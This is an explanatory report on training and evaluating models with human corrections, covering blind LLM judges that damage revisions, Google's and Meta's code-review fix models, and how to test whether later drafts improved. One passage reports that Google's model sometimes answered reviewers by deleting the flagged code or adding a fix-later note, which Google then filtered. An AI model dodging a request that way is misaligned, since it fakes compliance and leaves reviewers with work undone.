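Ordinary users produce far more feedback than experts, since every complaint to a chatbot is a comment on a draft. None of the experiments described here trained one model on experts' comments and another on users' complaints about the same drafts, so none directly measures the value of expertise. The nearest evidence comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found that logged conversations with many complaints improved a model slightly more than randomly chosen ones did, so complaints contain some useful information,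 but not much per conversation.

*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin et al., 2024) describes a system at Google that proposes a code change in response to a reviewer's comment. The team had hoped to learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of Google's engineers. But engineers seldom gave a thumbs-up to changes they accepted, and a thumbs-down could mean that either the comment or the proposed change was unhelpful. Since these users were experts, the problem was the format of the feedback.

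The code author's response to a comment was far more informative. Engineers can reply "Done." with one click after making the requested change. When Frömmgen and colleagues trained only on comments that had received this reply and no discussion, the share of comments for which the model found the right change rose by more than 20%. A chat user who copies the final answer into a document gives a similar but ambiguous signal, because people also copy wrong answers.

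Expertise should matter most where an error is hard to see. A user knows better than any specialist whether an answer dealt with their request, so their complaints about length, tone or a misread question are probably reliable. But a user who wrongly believes that a trial measured strokes won't object when an answer says it did.

An expert who lacks the source is in the same position. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied this with a language-model judge instead of a person. A model answered a task, the judge listed the answer's faults, and the model revised. In the "blind" condition, the judge didn't receive the material the answer had to respect. Automatic checks then scored the revision. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or of answers that were correct.

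| Feedback before the revision | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Faults listed by a blind judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Faults listed by an informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| None, only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Correct report from the automatic check | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On the instruction-following test, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements when it revised using the blind judge's comments, but broke 331 that it had already met. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as faults, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

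The headline result is an extreme case because its judge hadn't seen the task, while human reviewers nearly always know what the writer was asked to do. Two other conditions are closer to human review. In one, the judge saw the user's request but not the rules on length and format, much like an outside editor who doesn't know the house style. Its comments lowered the score by 8 points. In the other, the question-answering test, the judge saw the question but not the source passages. The answers got worse, but hardly more than when the model was told only to revise.

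Human reviewers should also do less harm than these judges, because a doctor who is unsure of a statement can look it up or leave it alone, while a model asked to list faults tends to list some. The drop in quality also depends on how readily the writer obeys bad comments, and Kumar and colleagues tested only models as writers. But human reviewers still can't detect a contradiction with a document they haven't read. The experiments involved no training, so they show damage only to the answer being revised, not to later drafts. Training on the damaged revisions could make that damage permanent.

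Two of their less demanding measures might also help human reviewers. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each fault cut its false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and removed almost no real ones. Showing it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, although false complaints rose slightly. An expert with five minutes per draft could read three sentences beside each claim instead of a 40-page trial report, which would take too long.

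### Code review at Google and Meta

Code review provides the largest collections of expert comments paired with the resulting changes. A colleague comments on particular lines, the author edits them, and the software saves both the comment and the edit. Google and Meta have each trained an editor model on these records and deployed it to their engineers.

About 60 million of the three billion examples in Google's initial training corpus came from code review. The company then fine-tuned the model on comments that people had written about specific lines. In the first version, engineers applied the model's change for 4.9% of all reviewers' comments. This rose to 7.5% in the second version, which let reviewers see and reject each proposed change first. Frömmgen and colleagues expect the system to save hundreds of thousands of engineer hours a year, but this is a projection from the acceptance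 rate.

The model sometimes responded to a reviewer's comment by inserting a note to fix the problem later, and sometimes by deleting the code in question. Google added filters to catch both kinds of response.

Meta's project used fewer records but checked them more carefully. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 5,000 pairs of review comments and code changes. Two experts kept only the pairs where the comment clearly asked for a change and the code's author had made it, which left 2,900. Contractors extended the set to 18,000 pairs over 14 weeks. A small model trained on their decisions then selected another 46,000 in less than a day.

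| Model | Same fix as the engineer's, in 206 test cases | Fixes applied, out of comments that called for a change | Fixes applied, out of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, 2,900 pairs | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, 64,000 pairs | 68.0% | 19.7% | 28.7% |

The trained models did better in every column, but the comments don't account for all of the improvement. Both Llama models had also been trained on Meta's internal code, and GPT-4o had not. Meta released the three models to its engineers one after another over the winter of 2024–25, so the acceptance rates come from different weeks and different work. The two Llama models differ by ten cases on the test set. Meta's 19.7% isn't comparable with Google's 7.5%, because Google counts all comments. Google's rate is about 15% of the comments for which its model proposed a change.

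Before the release, Meta ran randomized trials comparing GPT-4o's fixes with no fixes. In the first trial, reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at each change because they felt obliged to check the model's fix as well as the author's code. Maddila and colleagues then hid the fixes unless reviewers asked to see them, and the slowdown disappeared. But the total time from submitting a change to closing it was practically the same with and without the fixes, because at the rate at which they were accepted, they helped too little to make a visible difference.

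People wrote most of the code under review, so these results are about models that edit human drafts to address reviewers' comments. An acceptance rate measures how often code authors found a fix good enough to use. It doesn't measure whether the next draft, by a person or a model, needed fewer comments, which is what an organization hopes for when it trains a generator on corrections.

### How to test whether later drafts improved

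Suppose a medical publisher trains its generator on a year of corrections to trial summaries, and its editors now make fewer changes than they did a year ago. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because the editors have changed too. In the patent study, students took 29% less time per sentence by the fifth day than on the first, about eight times the saving from the adaptive system. Simply comparing the two days would have attributed the students' learning to the system.

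The publisher therefore needs several versions of the generator working on the same new tasks in the same weeks:

| Version | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Current generator, without the corrections | Shows what would have happened anyway |
| Same generator, trained on the corrections | The version under test |
| Same generator, trained equally long on its own unreviewed drafts | Shows the effect of extra training alone |
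| Newest available model, without the corrections | Shows what switching models would achieve |
| Newest available model, with relevant corrections in its prompt | Shows whether the corrections still add anything |

Developers usually omit the third version, although the random markings in the translation study show why it is useful. The fourth is the hardest to beat because a newer model may already avoid most of the faults that the editors spent a year correcting.

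The tasks should be trials published after the last correction, so that no version has trained on them. They should also include cases where the opposite of each lesson is correct. For example, the publisher could pick 50 trials that measured only blood pressure and 50 that counted strokes. If the corrected generator stops claiming that drugs prevent strokes for the first group but also becomes vague about proven benefits for the second, it has learned to hedge rather than to read the results. A set of unrelated tasks would show whether training did the kind of damage that Gekhman and colleagues found.

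Experts should then compare the drafts against the source without knowing which version of the generator produced them. At least some of these experts must have contributed no corrections, because otherwise the test may only show that the generator has learned its reviewers' taste. To measure editing time, the publisher can copy the patent study's design, in which different people edit the two versions of each document. Editing time alone isn't enough, since a draft with well-hidden errors is quick to edit.

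The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If experts truly prefer the corrected version 60% of the time, about 190 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. At ten minutes per pair, that is about 32 hours of expert work. A true preference of 55% would take about 780 pairs, or 130 hours. Each additional version adds to the total, so a publisher with little time should start by comparing the corrected generator with the newest model.

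If the newest model performs best, the publisher should switch to it and have the editors review a sample of its drafts. The publisher can then keep the stored corrections for faults that still appear in those drafts and drop the rest from the prompt.
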